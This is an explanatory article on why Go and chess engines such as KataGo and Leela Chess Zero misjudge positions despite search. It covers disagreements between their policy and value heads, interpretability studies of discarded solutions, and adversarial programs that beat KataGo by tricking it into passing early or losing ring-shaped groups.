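Four-piece chess endgames are small enough for a search to reach checkmate. Go endgame puzzles are harder, and deeper search didn't always help with them. Husna and Müller tested KataGo's 18-block network with search budgets of 100 to 102,400 visits on the 22 difficult puzzles that White can win by half a point. The first 100 visits raised its success rate from 58% to 74%. The rate rose further with more visits, then fell. A much weaker 6-block network improved more steadily, but reached only about 60% at 102,400 visits, up from 44% at 100.

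In one puzzle, P9 is one of four winning moves. KataGo begins to choose it after 1,600 visits, but with a deeper search the estimated value of P9 drops again and the engine switches to C5, which loses. Its estimated win rates for all the losing moves stay high throughout. Low priors can't explain the error, because the search has visited both winning and losing moves many times.

The puzzle in which K1 is the only winning move is even clearer evidence that the value is the problem. KataGo's policy at first favours J13, but the search correctly moves away from it to F11. F11 has a low prior, so the prior did not keep the search from exploring. But F11 loses too, and after 25,600 visits it receives almost all the remaining visits. The estimate for K1 rises for a while and then falls. Husna and Müller attribute such failures to the network not having learned the relative values of similar-looking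 endgame moves.

Few real games are as close as these puzzles, so they show only that a value error can survive 200,000 visits, not how often it does. (The attacks on whole games test search at millions of visits.)

Search traps combine both kinds of error. A trap is a move that looks good but allows the opponent a short forced win. Averaging handles traps poorly because one refutation is enough to lose the game, while the move's value is an average over all the replies the search has tried. If the policy gives the refutation a low prior, the search visits weaker replies instead, and the trap keeps a high value. With the numbers from the earlier example, the search would first visit the refutation only after about 1,660 visits to the trap. The rook move described earlier, which Leela Chess Zero recommended although it allowed a forced checkmate, looks like such a trap.

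### Search as a way of finding errors

A search looks for the move with the highest estimated value, so it tends to find moves whose values are overestimated. In *Searching Beyond the Data*, Segan, Pysher and colleagues (2026) measured how much this harms drafting in Heroes of the Storm, a video game in which two teams take turns choosing heroes before a match. Their AlphaZero-style search relied on a model that predicts the winner from the chosen heroes, the map, the players' skill level and statistics from past games. They trained the model on about 1.87 million human drafts.

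The search often chose hero combinations that were rare in the training data. In 63% of its teams, some combination of three heroes had appeared together fewer than 25 times, compared with 5% of human teams. Yet on 260,539 later games, the model was no less accurate for human teams with rare combinations than for those with common ones. Its main measurable error was overrating the tenth of human teams with the best predicted teamwork by about 1.45 percentage points, whether their combinations were rare or common.

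To measure the effect of such errors, Segan and colleagues built simulated versions of the game in which every team has a known true value. Giving the search these true values instead of the model's raised its win rate by an average of 1.6 points (95% interval 0.2 to 3.6). The effect of the errors depends heavily on how the model is trained. When the training data's summary statistics included the outcomes the model was supposed to predict, the model became overconfident. Search then produced drafts that the model scored higher but independent models scored lower.

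The loss of 1.6 points is small next to the errors in Go, where two stones can shift a win-rate estimate by more than 50 points. Nobody was trying to mislead the drafting model, and the 1.6 points is an average over many drafts, whereas Lan and colleagues need only one bad position in each game. In Go, unlike in drafting, a search that reaches the end of a game gets the exact result from the rules. But in the middle of a 300-move game, a search of 50 visits rarely gets that far, so nearly all of its information comes from the value head.

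## Why can the value and the policy contradict each other?

The policy head rates moves and the value head rates positions, so comparing them takes an extra step: play a move, then evaluate the position it leads to. Write *p*(*a*|*s*) for the policy's probability of move *a*, and *V*(*s*→*a*) for the win rate after that move, seen from the side of the player who made it. In a consistent network,

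$$V(s)=\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,V(s\to a)$$

If a player picks moves at random according to the policy, the Bellman equation says that a position's value is the average of the values after each move, weighted by the move's probability. Suppose the policy gives 90% to a move that leads to a win rate of 0.95, and the other 10% to moves that lead to a win rate of 0.05. The current position should then have a value of 0.86. If the value head returns 0.20, the two heads contradict each other.

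The value and the policy can also contradict each other one move ahead. Suppose the policy gives 90% to a move that leads to a position valued at 0.05, and 10% to a move that leads to one valued at 0.95. A value of 0.14 for the current position then matches the policy-weighted average, but a player who compared the values after each move would choose the second move. A confident policy and a low value don't conflict by themselves, since even a lost position has a best move.

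### The loss doesn't require agreement

Training scores the value and the policy separately, and Grupen and colleagues attribute policy-value misalignment directly to this. They looked for misalignment in three games whose true results a computer can work out: Tic-Tac-Toe, a 4-by-4 version of it, and Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a vertical grid and try to line up four.

Tic-Tac-Toe has fewer than 6,000 legal positions, so Grupen and colleagues could check all of them. After 500,000 training games the engine played perfectly, but its value head was badly wrong in some positions. They measured squared error on values from −1 to 1, so the largest possible error is 4. An error above 1 means the value head predicts the wrong winner. They found one cluster of errors above 1 and another above 3.5, where the value head gives a won position a win rate below 7% or a lost one a win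 rate above 93%.

The errors were largest in positions that the engine had rarely or never visited during training. In one published example, the policy picks the winning move, but the value head predicts a loss for the same position. This doesn't weaken the engine's play, because a search of 25 visits easily reaches the end of such a short game and gets the exact result from the rules. Grupen (2023) describes such failures as "disguised by search" in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, a dissertation that covers the same work.

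### A measure of misalignment, and what it includes

To put a number on the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turn the value head into a second policy that looks one move ahead:

$$\pi_v(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{V(s\to a)}}{\sum_b e^{V(s\to b)}}$$

Here the values run from −1 to 1. The misalignment is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the engine's policy π<sub>p</sub> and this value policy:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_p\,\Vert\,\pi_v)=\sum_a \pi_p(a\mid s)\log\frac{\pi_p(a\mid s)}{\pi_v(a\mid s)}$$

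The measure is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the engine favours moves that have little weight in the value policy. Because π<sub>p</sub> is the distribution of search visits, not the output of the policy head, the measure compares the value head with a search that has already used both heads.

This measure also gives a positive score to positions without any contradiction. Because values are limited to the range from −1 to 1, the value policy π<sub>v</sub> always stays fairly flat. If one move wins, three lose and the value head evaluates all four correctly, π<sub>v</sub> gives the winning move only 71%. A search that puts every visit on that move scores 0.34 (with natural logarithms). Ties inflate the score more. All nine opening moves in Tic-Tac-Toe lead to a draw, so a perfect value head rates them equally, and a search that puts every visit on the centre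 scores 2.20.

Grupen and colleagues trained a comparison engine from random starting positions so that its training covered the whole game. Its value head made almost no large errors, yet its misalignment was higher than the standard engine's. They conclude that accurate values can still be inconsistent with the policy. However, if the values are right and the engine also chooses correct moves, the two don't contradict each other, so much of that misalignment score probably comes from the flatness of π<sub>v</sub>.

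### Finding bad positions and training on them

The two larger games have too many positions to check them all, so Grupen and colleagues made the engine play itself using the moves with the fewest search visits. This leads to positions that normal self-play would avoid. Across 100,000 games, they collected every endgame position in which the squared value error exceeded 1.

They then trained a second engine with a method called VISA-VIS, which makes two changes:

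- **Value-informed selection (VIS).** During training games, the engine draws some moves from its search visits and the others from π<sub>v</sub>, switching at random.
- **Value-informed symmetric augmentation (VISA).** For each position it stores, the engine evaluates rotated, reflected and colour-swapped copies. It adds the copy whose value differs most from that of the original to the training data.

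VISA-VIS presumably works through the choice of training positions, since it doesn't add a consistency term to the loss. When the value head overrates a move, the engine would sometimes play it, and training on the result of the game would then correct the value.

In ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe, VISA-VIS reduced the share of positions with a squared error above 3 from about 4% to 0.6%. The average error on positions that normal training had missed fell from 1.44 to 0.64, and misalignment fell by half. On the positions that had misled the standard engine in the larger games, the results were:

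| Game | Positions | Squared value error, standard → VISA-VIS | Misalignment, standard → VISA-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-by-4 Tic-Tac-Toe | 10,241 | 2.63 → 1.20 | 1.41 → 0.327 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 → 1.29 | 0.975 → 0.425 |

Training with VISA-VIS took about as many games as the standard method in 4-by-4 Tic-Tac-Toe, and fewer on average in Connect Four.

The remaining errors, 1.20 and 1.29, still exceed the cutoff of 1 that Grupen and colleagues used to select these positions. VISA-VIS therefore reduces the errors but still predicts the wrong winner in many of the positions. The comparison also favours the new engine, because the positions were chosen for the old engine's failures. A second standard engine, trained from a different random start, would probably do better on them too. A fairer test would search for new positions that mislead VISA-VIS itself, but the paper reports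 no such search.

### Do small games say much about Go?

Go engines train with the same kind of loss, so nothing forces their value and policy heads to agree either. Their training also leaves far more positions unvisited. Half a million games leave gaps even in Tic-Tac-Toe, and self-play will only ever reach a tiny fraction of Go positions.

But the engines differ greatly in size. Grupen and colleagues used networks with two or four residual blocks, while the KataGo network that Lan and colleagues used as their examiner has 40. A larger network trained on millions of varied games may generalise far better to positions it hasn't seen. AlphaGo Zero also already used part of the remedy, training on rotated and reflected copies of its positions. We therefore can't tell from small games how often the value and policy heads of a Go engine disagree.

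The Go attacks described so far don't settle the question either. Lan and colleagues searched for value errors and policy errors separately, and they don't report whether the policy still chose a good move in positions where the value was wrong. Grupen and colleagues suggest that misalignment may explain the known failures of Go engines, but they didn't measure misalignment in a Go engine.

### When the training targets conflict

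The value and policy heads can contradict each other because they learn from different targets, which are not always correct. The policy head learns from search visits, while the value head learns from the results of games. A player in a lost position may win because the opponent makes a mistake, and the value head then learns to rate that position as a win.

Kong and colleagues counted how often this happens by comparing an AlphaZero-style engine with exact solvers for Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. Of 814 Connect Four positions that the solver rated as lost for the player to move, that player went on to win 117 (14.4%). In Chomp the figure was 3.1% on a 9-by-10 board and 4.3% on a 10-by-11 board. These games were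 self-play by networks that had already finished training, so they only indicate what the training data may have looked like.

The Chomp solver gives each position a Grundy number, the smallest non-negative integer not assigned to any position reachable in one move. The finished game is numbered 0, and so is every position in which the player to move loses against perfect play. A winning player must therefore always move to a position numbered 0.

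Kong and colleagues also trained a version with an additional loss term that rewards the policy head for matching the solver's best moves. Each row below covers 60 full games from three training runs, and a smaller set of positions reached by random moves:

| Game and training | Best moves in full games | Best moves from random positions | Moves before the first mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10, standard | 60.9% | 17 of 34 | 0 |
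| Chomp 9×10, with solver | 94.8% | 34 of 34 | 11.9 |
| Chomp 10×11, standard | 47.4% | 14 of 35 | 0 |
| Chomp 10×11, with solver | 100% | 29 of 35 | no mistakes |
| Connect Four, standard | 78.5% | 33 of 56 | 0.9 |
| Connect Four, with solver | 84.9% | 43 of 56 | 5.3 |

The standard engine chose the wrong first move on rectangular Chomp boards, but it found the right move on every winning turn on square boards, where a simple mirroring strategy wins. In Connect Four, the solver's score also depends on how quickly a player wins, so some of the moves counted as mistakes probably still win, but more slowly.

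The extra loss term corrects only the policy head. The value head still learns from game results, which didn't consistently become a more accurate guide to which positions are won or lost. In Connect Four, the share of theoretically lost positions that the player went on to win rose from 14.4% to 17.4%, and in 9-by-10 Chomp it rose from 3.1% to 14.0%. In 10-by-11 Chomp, where the engine played full games perfectly, it fell to zero. So the policy can improve while the value targets remain misleading. However, the study evaluates moves and doesn't measure whether the two heads disagree more often as a result. The method also needs a solver, and none exists for full-sized Go.

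Kong and colleagues tried a third version of the engine for Chomp, which received the last three positions instead of only the current one. It did worse on the 9-by-10 board (48.3% best moves) and about the same on the 10-by-11 board (46.3%). Perfect play in Chomp requires only the current position, so the earlier ones gave the network more to process without adding any information it needed. Go engines need some history to determine which moves are legal, but that history can also cause them to misjudge which moves are good.

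### The policy leans on the latest moves

Lan and colleagues found that the policy relies too heavily on the latest move, which fits how their attack works. The attack adds its stones at the end of the game record, so the network receives a meaningless stone, or a pass, as the latest move.

In normal games, the latest move is a useful clue to the best reply because players often have to answer a threat near it. Self-play therefore rewards a policy that favors nearby moves. Strong engines rarely play a pointless stone in the middle of a fight, so the network gets little training in when to ignore the latest move.

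Lan and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no retraining. It takes the position *s* and builds a second input *s̄* with the same stones but a different order of recent moves. The network evaluates both, and the engine uses the average:

$$p_r(a\mid s)=\frac{p(a\mid s)+p(a\mid\bar{s})}{2}$$

The paper's formula for *s̄* lists two of the moves twice, so the exact order is unclear, but the aim is to show the network the same board with a different most recent move. The new order must also be legal, and captures can make it illegal.

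Suppose the policy gives 60% to a blunder and 5% to the right move in the original order, but 5% and 85% in the new order. The averages are 32.5% for the blunder and 45% for the right move, so the engine plays the right move. If the policy instead gives them 95% and 1% in the original order and 15% and 70% in the new one, the averages are 55% and 35.5%, and the engine still blunders. Averaging therefore helps only when the new order favors the right move by a larger margin than the original order favors the blunder.

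In the test on KataGo's raw network, which used the 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games and an η<sub>adv</sub> of 0.5, averaging lowered the success rate of policy attacks from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with two. Lan and colleagues point out that averaging, which needs only two network evaluations, resists the attack better than KataGo with 25 visits, against which the attack succeeded in 79% of games with one stone and 100% with two.

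The sample is small. The one-stone result corresponds to a drop from 16 games to 11. If averaging made no difference and five games changed, all five would change in the same direction about 6% of the time. The two-stone result rests on two games, which would change in the same direction half the time. Lan and colleagues also don't report how averaging affects the engine's strength in ordinary games.

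With averaging, two added stones still misled the policy in 17 of the 19 games, so the order of the latest moves explains only part of the failure. The added stones are on the board in both inputs, and probably also among the five recent moves that KataGo's network receives.

The network's reliance on the latest move could make the policy contradict the value one move later. In the example where KataGo misses the capture at E1, the latest moves in the policy head's input are two irrelevant stones. Once the search plays E1, the capture becomes the latest move, so the input now indicates the right part of the board. The value head may then detect a win that the policy missed. Lan and colleagues didn't test this, and they applied the averaging only to the policy, so it isn't known how much the value head depends on move order.

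In chess, the history of earlier positions can't fully explain the contradiction. One version of Leela Chess Zero's network doesn't use earlier positions, yet its final policy still ranks other moves above some winning moves that its intermediate layers had ranked first.

### Solutions that the last layers discard

That finding comes from *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025), a study of how a Leela Chess Zero network arrives at its policy. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 95 million parameters. It keeps 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares. Each layer updates these numbers, and the policy and value heads both use the final result.

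The logit lens is a technique for finding which move the network would choose after a given layer. It works by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero, keeping those layers' rescaling steps, and passing the result to the unchanged policy head. The intermediate policies played recognisable chess and became stronger with depth. In a tournament without search, the policy was rated 1,055 after the tenth layer, 1,670 after the fourteenth and 2,268 after the last.

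The last layer thus adds about 600 Elo points, but it replaces some correct answers with wrong ones. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if an intermediate layer solves it and the final output doesn't. The network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, and their figures imply that it forgot roughly 450.

For a closer study, they selected difficult puzzles with forced solutions from a database of about 900,000. They kept a puzzle only if the network, once given the correct first move, assigned more than 50% probability to each of its own later moves. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which they compared with 23,601 similarly filtered puzzles that the network solved.

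The network sometimes favors the correct move in an earlier layer but drops it by the final output. In 87.3% of these cases, the solution gives up material at some point, and in 76.9% the correct first move is a check. The network replaces the correct move with a quiet one in 68.3% of cases. In one puzzle, Black wins by sacrificing a rook with a capture on g4. This move had 88% of the probability after the eleventh layer and 61% after the fourteenth, but only 12% in the final output, where two cautious rook moves ranked higher.

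An intermediate layer might also find such moves without looking ahead. Early layers favour captures and checks, and a crude preference for them would solve many puzzles by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the network looks ahead in these positions by cutting a connection identified in earlier research. It carries information from the square where the solution's third move lands to the square where its first move lands. They cut it in 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which other tests indicated look-ahead and the fourteenth layer still ranked the correct move first. The correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all 4,095 other connections in the same part of the network.

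So calculation contributes to at least some of the discarded solutions. The 29.9% is a lower bound because the information can travel by other routes, but it does not show how many of the remaining solutions came from a simple bias toward attacking moves.

### The contradiction appears one move ahead

Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head rates the player's winning chances higher once the correct move is on the board than after the move that the policy prefers. This looks like a clear case of one head knowing what the other doesn't. But the value head sees different positions here from the one in which the policy has to choose. On the puzzle position itself, it doesn't recognise the win either:

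| Puzzles | Win | Draw | Loss | Win after the correct move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 42.1% | 36.3% | 75.6% |
| Solved | 63.0% | 21.6% | 15.4% | 88.6% |

The low value is consistent with the policy under the Bellman equation. On average in forgotten puzzles, the policy gives the correct move a 16.9% probability, and the value head estimates a 75.7% chance of winning after that move, which contributes 12.8 percentage points to the expected value. The other moves have a combined probability of 83.1% but contribute only 10.2 points, because few of them lead to a win. The total is 23.0%, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%.

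The agreement holds for averages but is looser in single positions. In the puzzle with the rook on g4, the value head gives Black a 97.9% chance of winning after the capture. The policy puts 12% of its probability on the capture, so Black's chance in the puzzle position should be at least 12%, but the value head gives 4.5%.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the agreement to the value head's training, which teaches it the results of games played by this kind of engine, not the objective truth. That can't fully explain the low values, because self-play uses search. When they ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. An engine that searches like this would usually play the winning move, so a value head that predicted its results well should give a high win rate. It seems more likely that both heads miss the win for a common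 reason, since they take their input from the same final layer.

This also means that separate training can't fully explain the contradiction. If these positions had occurred in training, the search would have given the policy the right move as its target, and the results would mostly have given the value head a win, so the two targets would mostly have been consistent and correct. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network fails to generalise to rare positions, not that the training objective rewards the wrong answer.

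The measure that Grupen and colleagues use would mostly miss contradictions in these puzzles between the policy head and the value one move later. It compares one-step values with search visits, and after a median of 861 visits, the search and the value head rank the same move first in nearly every forgotten puzzle. Detecting the contradictions requires using the raw policy instead of search visits.

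The 97.0% figure comes from comparing only two moves in each puzzle, so it doesn't mean that choosing moves by one-step value would solve 97% of the puzzles. Still, search depends on this preference. The engine plays the correct first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles with eight visits and in 99.1% with 2,048. The training search failed to favour the correct move in 49 puzzles, and in most of these the value head wrongly rates the position after that move as losing.

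### Is a preference for safety responsible?

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe moves, which is sensible in ordinary games. To test this, they used an old version of Stockfish's hand-written scoring terms for features such as king safety and threats. They calculated how much each legal move changes each score, then averaged the changes, weighted by each layer's move probabilities. Early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats. Later layers put more weight on protecting the engine's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

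They then changed the network's internal state directly. Using 10,000 positions from computer games, they found the direction in that state that increases the final policy's emphasis on reducing the opponent's threats. During the puzzles, they shifted the state in the opposite direction after the fourteenth layer. This steering recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the settings. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had solved before. Steering in random directions helped much less.

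Steering the network away from caution is enough to restore most of the discarded moves. The result is weaker evidence that caution removed them in the first place, because aggressive moves tend to solve puzzles. The solutions to 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles begin with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so almost any push towards such moves should raise the score. Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to restore.

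Sandmann and colleagues checked for this problem by measuring how closely each of Stockfish's terms tracks captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Terms that track these moves more closely tend to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety-related terms steered better than this relationship predicts, so a preference for certain types of move doesn't account for the whole effect. The tests measured puzzle solving, not playing strength, which a bolder policy could easily reduce.

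The puzzles also aren't attacks, because they come from real games and nobody altered them to mislead the network. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, the network handles a nearly identical position correctly. The Lichess puzzles have no such comparison position, although they are unusual in having one clearly best move. Forgetting occurs in several Leela Chess Zero networks, while the steering and look-ahead experiments cover only one.

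It is unknown whether Go networks discard solutions in the same way. According to Sandmann and colleagues, an earlier study applied the logit lens to Leela Zero but measured only how far each layer's policy was from the final one. KataGo's mistake at E11, where it saves four stones and gives up a much larger capture, doesn't require a general preference for safety. It looks like misplaced caution, but changing the latest move in that position is enough to make KataGo choose the capture.

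## Can an opponent exploit these errors in a real game?

An opponent in a real game can influence the position only through its own moves. It can't add stones to the record or start from a chosen puzzle, so it has to steer the engine into a position that the engine misjudges. Wang and colleagues trained two programs that do this to KataGo. One gets KataGo to pass too early, which works only when KataGo searches very little. The other captures a ring-shaped group, and it still won most of its games when KataGo used ten million visits per move.

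### Training an opponent to beat one engine

An adversarial policy learns from games against a victim whose network stays frozen, rather than from self-play, and it trains only on positions where it is to move. Wang and colleagues let their adversaries run KataGo's network on any position but not read its weights, which is no more access than anyone gets by downloading the engine.

The adversary also searches, with 600 visits per move. On its own turns, the search uses the PUCT formula with the adversary's network. On the victim's turns, it draws a move at random according to the probabilities from KataGo's policy head, so it predicts what KataGo will play instead of looking for the best reply as an ordinary search does. Suppose a trap fails against exactly one reply, and KataGo's policy gives that reply a probability of 2%. An ordinary search that finds the reply rejects the trap, but the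 adversary's search gives the trap a win rate of about 98%.

The adversary's prediction of KataGo's moves is accurate only if KataGo plays without search. If KataGo does search, the adversary can run a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the adversary's search tree, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's visit count. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with the simpler prediction and used the full search only in some tests.

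The adversary starts from random weights and would lose almost every early game against a strong victim, so it first trains against older, weaker KataGo networks. It moves on to a stronger one when its win rate passes a threshold (50% at first, later 75%). For the attack on ring-shaped groups, this curriculum began with a 6-block network without search, continued to the strongest 40-block network, and then raised that network's visits in steps to 131,072. The adversary's network also has KataGo's extra outputs, which help at the beginning because even a lost game shows who ended up owning each intersection.

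An adversary could beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness or by playing better Go. To show that their adversaries exploit a weakness, Wang and colleagues test whether human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, can beat them. A Go novice on the team beat both adversaries. The one that captures rings also played more than 2,300 games on the online server KGS, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

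### The passing attack

Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary secures one corner and leaves stones scattered through the much larger area that KataGo controls. Under the softened Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo must capture these dead stones for the area to count as its own. KataGo passes without capturing them, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The adversary gets points for its corner, but KataGo gets none for most of its area.

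Against KataGo's raw network, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%). KataGo played without search, so the immediate fault was the high probability that its policy head gave to passing. But the value head was just as wrong. In a separate set of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and after its last move its value output was above 99.5% in every game. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points when the adversary was one move away from winning by 86. The two heads are consistent here, since a player who really was 134 points ahead could safely pass.

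A small amount of search stops the attack. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate dropped to 15%. When the adversary simulated KataGo's search in full, it won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. Neither version could exploit KataGo at 32 or more visits, probably because the refutation is only two moves deep. Once the search tries a pass for KataGo followed by a pass for the adversary, that branch ends and the search gets the exact result. However, this adversary had trained only against victims without search, so the figures may understate how well a passing attack trained against 32 visits could do.

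Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it can't pass while it has a legal move outside its own provably safe territory. The adversary lost all 1,600 games against the patched engine, which confirms that its earlier wins depended on KataGo passing too early.

The patch creates a new weakness in positions called seki, where opposing groups share their last liberties and whoever plays there first loses stones. Passing can be the right move, but the patch prevents it. Another adversary learned to set up such positions against the patched engine, although it lost to the unpatched one.

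### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched engine, using 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. This adversary learned an attack that doesn't involve passing. It first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside, fills its liberties and captures it.

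In one game the team analysed, KataGo used 1,600 visits and its estimated win rate passed 90% before move 10. The adversary started the inner group at move 20 and began the outer encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with straightforward moves that someone who had played Go for a few months might find, but it didn't play any of them.

The attack also works on KataGo without the patch. In the results below, the last column gives exact 95% intervals:

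| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw network) | 1,000 | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 96–98% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 69–91% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 58–84% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's raw network plays like a weak professional and that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. At 512 visits, they estimate it is more than 600 Elo points ahead of the best human. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

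The drop between 4,096 visits and a million is too large to be chance, so search does help. The further drop to 72% at ten million visits is only five games in 50, which could easily be chance. KataGo also ran more search threads at ten million visits (1,024) than at a million (10), and more threads make the engine weaker at the same visit count.

KataGo's developer has since trained the engine on cyclic positions, but new versions of the attack still beat it, as Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*

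### The value during a cyclic game

KataGo typically stays more than 99% confident in games it loses to this attack, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues measured this error with the cross-entropy loss, which is −ln *q* when KataGo gives the eventual winner a probability of *q*. The loss is 0.69 for an even guess and 4.6 for 99% confidence in the wrong player. At 4,096 visits, the average loss in games the adversary won was well above its level in ordinary self-play for most of the game, and approached that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end.

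KataGo's confidence sometimes fluctuates rather than collapsing all at once. In one game, its estimated chance of winning swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272, while the players took turns recapturing the same point. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident. Its value head learned from games against KataGo, so it can correctly predict a win in a position that would be lost against good play.

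The value head treats a doomed ring as safe across the positions searched, so averaging can't reduce the error and the search doesn't favor a move that saves the ring. The policy head must also fail, because the adversary won every game against the network playing without search. The experiments never correct one head while leaving the other unchanged, so they don't show how much each contributes to the defeats with search.

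### Keeping the capture out of the search's reach

Search can correct the value once it reaches positions in which the ring is gone, so it matters how many moves separate KataGo's last chance to save the game from the capture. Wang and colleagues counted these moves in two samples of 25 games. The average was 6.4 in games that an earlier version of the adversary won against KataGo at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 in games that the final version won against KataGo at ten million visits.

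A rough calculation shows why two more moves make a difference. If all values look equal, the PUCT formula distributes visits roughly in proportion to the priors. Suppose every move in the capturing sequence has a prior of 20%. The share of visits that follow the whole sequence is then

$$0.2^6\approx 0.000064\quad\text{or}\quad 0.2^8\approx 0.0000026$$

for six and eight moves. Out of a million visits, about 64 reach the capture in the first case and about 3 in the second. Even the 64 are far too few to change an average over a million visits by themselves, though they may redirect the search further down the tree.

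For each of ten games that KataGo lost to the earlier adversary, an expert on the team picked the last position that KataGo could still have won. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but with 500,000 it found a winning move in eight. The final adversary's traps are much deeper. The team took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, and KataGo still chose a losing move in all five with a billion visits for each.

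The 82% win rate at a million visits probably understates the weakness. In a set of 50 games at this level, the adversary lost nine, five of them after reaching a winning position. It had predicted KataGo's replies from the policy head alone, and so wrongly predicted that KataGo wouldn't defend. When it also simulated some of KataGo's search, it found the correct move in all five positions. One position took more than 10 simulated visits but no more than 100, and the hardest took 100,000. Winning those five games would have raised the adversary's score to 46 out of 50, or 92%.

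### Where in the network does the error arise?

To look for the source of the error, Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activations on pairs of nearly identical boards. One board has a complete ring, and the other has a ring they broke by recolouring a stone or moving it one point. The change does not affect the best move or the status of any group, and it alters the score by at most a point. Many KataGo networks nevertheless evaluate the two boards very differently. The method resembles Lan and colleagues' value attack, except that it recolours or moves a stone instead of adding one.

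At layer 25, the activations for the two boards are similar. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (grids with one number per intersection) differ across the entire board. The same channels stand out when the team compares the original network with one trained on cyclic positions. In a control with two boards where the ring was already broken, changing a stone didn't produce the effect.

These channels respond to rings, but that doesn't prove they cause the misjudgement. The retrained network begins to differ from the original in earlier layers, clearly by layers 21 and 22, and Wang and colleagues say layer 26 may only show the effects of an error that starts in an earlier layer. They also examined only a handful of positions and didn't change the channels to see whether the evaluation improved. The steering experiments on Leela Chess Zero did make that kind of change. Because layer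 26 belongs to the shared trunk, this result doesn't link the error to either head in particular.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that the network misjudges ring-shaped groups because it counts their liberties more than once. A convolutional network works out a group's liberties by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. In a ring, the information can travel all the way round to where it started, and the network may be unable to detect that it has already counted those liberties. It could then evaluate a ring with 5 liberties as if it had 10 or 15, and rate it very safe.

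A commenter on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* suggests why training wouldn't correct this. The commenter estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a simple counting method that fails on rings would almost always work, and self-play would put little pressure on the network to learn a better one. The commenter was more than 70% confident in this explanation, which the activation study neither confirms nor rules out.

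### Do other engines share the weakness?

Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary against two other engines without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo had 80,000. The 95% intervals are about 3% to 12% and 1% to 8%, so the results don't show which engine resists the attack better.

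Although these rates are lower than the 97.3% against KataGo, they still suggest that both engines are vulnerable, because even the best human players almost never beat either one and this adversary plays like a beginner. The adversary also had a handicap in these matches, because its search still used KataGo's policy to predict the opponent's replies. The attack takes more than a hundred moves to set up, which gives a different engine many chances to play an unexpected move. Such a move can break the encirclement even if the engine does not detect the threat to the ring.

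A network can be very easy to exploit even if a particular adversary has a low win rate against it. After long training against the newest KataGo network, the passing adversary won only about 22% of its games against an older 20-block network playing without search, because it had specialised in beating the newest one. Yet the same 20-block network lost every game to a program that played random legal moves.

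The cyclic adversary had a similar problem with KataGo's early 6-block network. Wang and colleagues examined those games and concluded that the network probably didn't recognise the trap. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

The strongest evidence that other engines share the weakness comes from games played by Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team. After studying the adversary's games, he used its strategy without a computer's help to beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, which ran a customised KataGo. He still won when he gave this bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Unlike the adversary, a human can adapt the plan when the engine plays something unexpected.

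The paper reports that Pelrine beat Leela Zero but gives no human win rate, so the result doesn't measure how often the attack works against it. The win does show that a search of 100,000 visits doesn't protect Leela Zero from the attack. Leela Zero's value head was the most robust in the comparison with added stones, but that robustness evidently doesn't carry over to rings.

### Which kind of attack is realistic?

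Wang and colleagues object that the positions in Lan and colleagues' attack are unrealistic. The added stones enter the game record as moves, so the record implies that the target itself has just passed or played a pointless stone, which KataGo would hardly ever do. They add that an attacker who can dictate one of the engine's moves has easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

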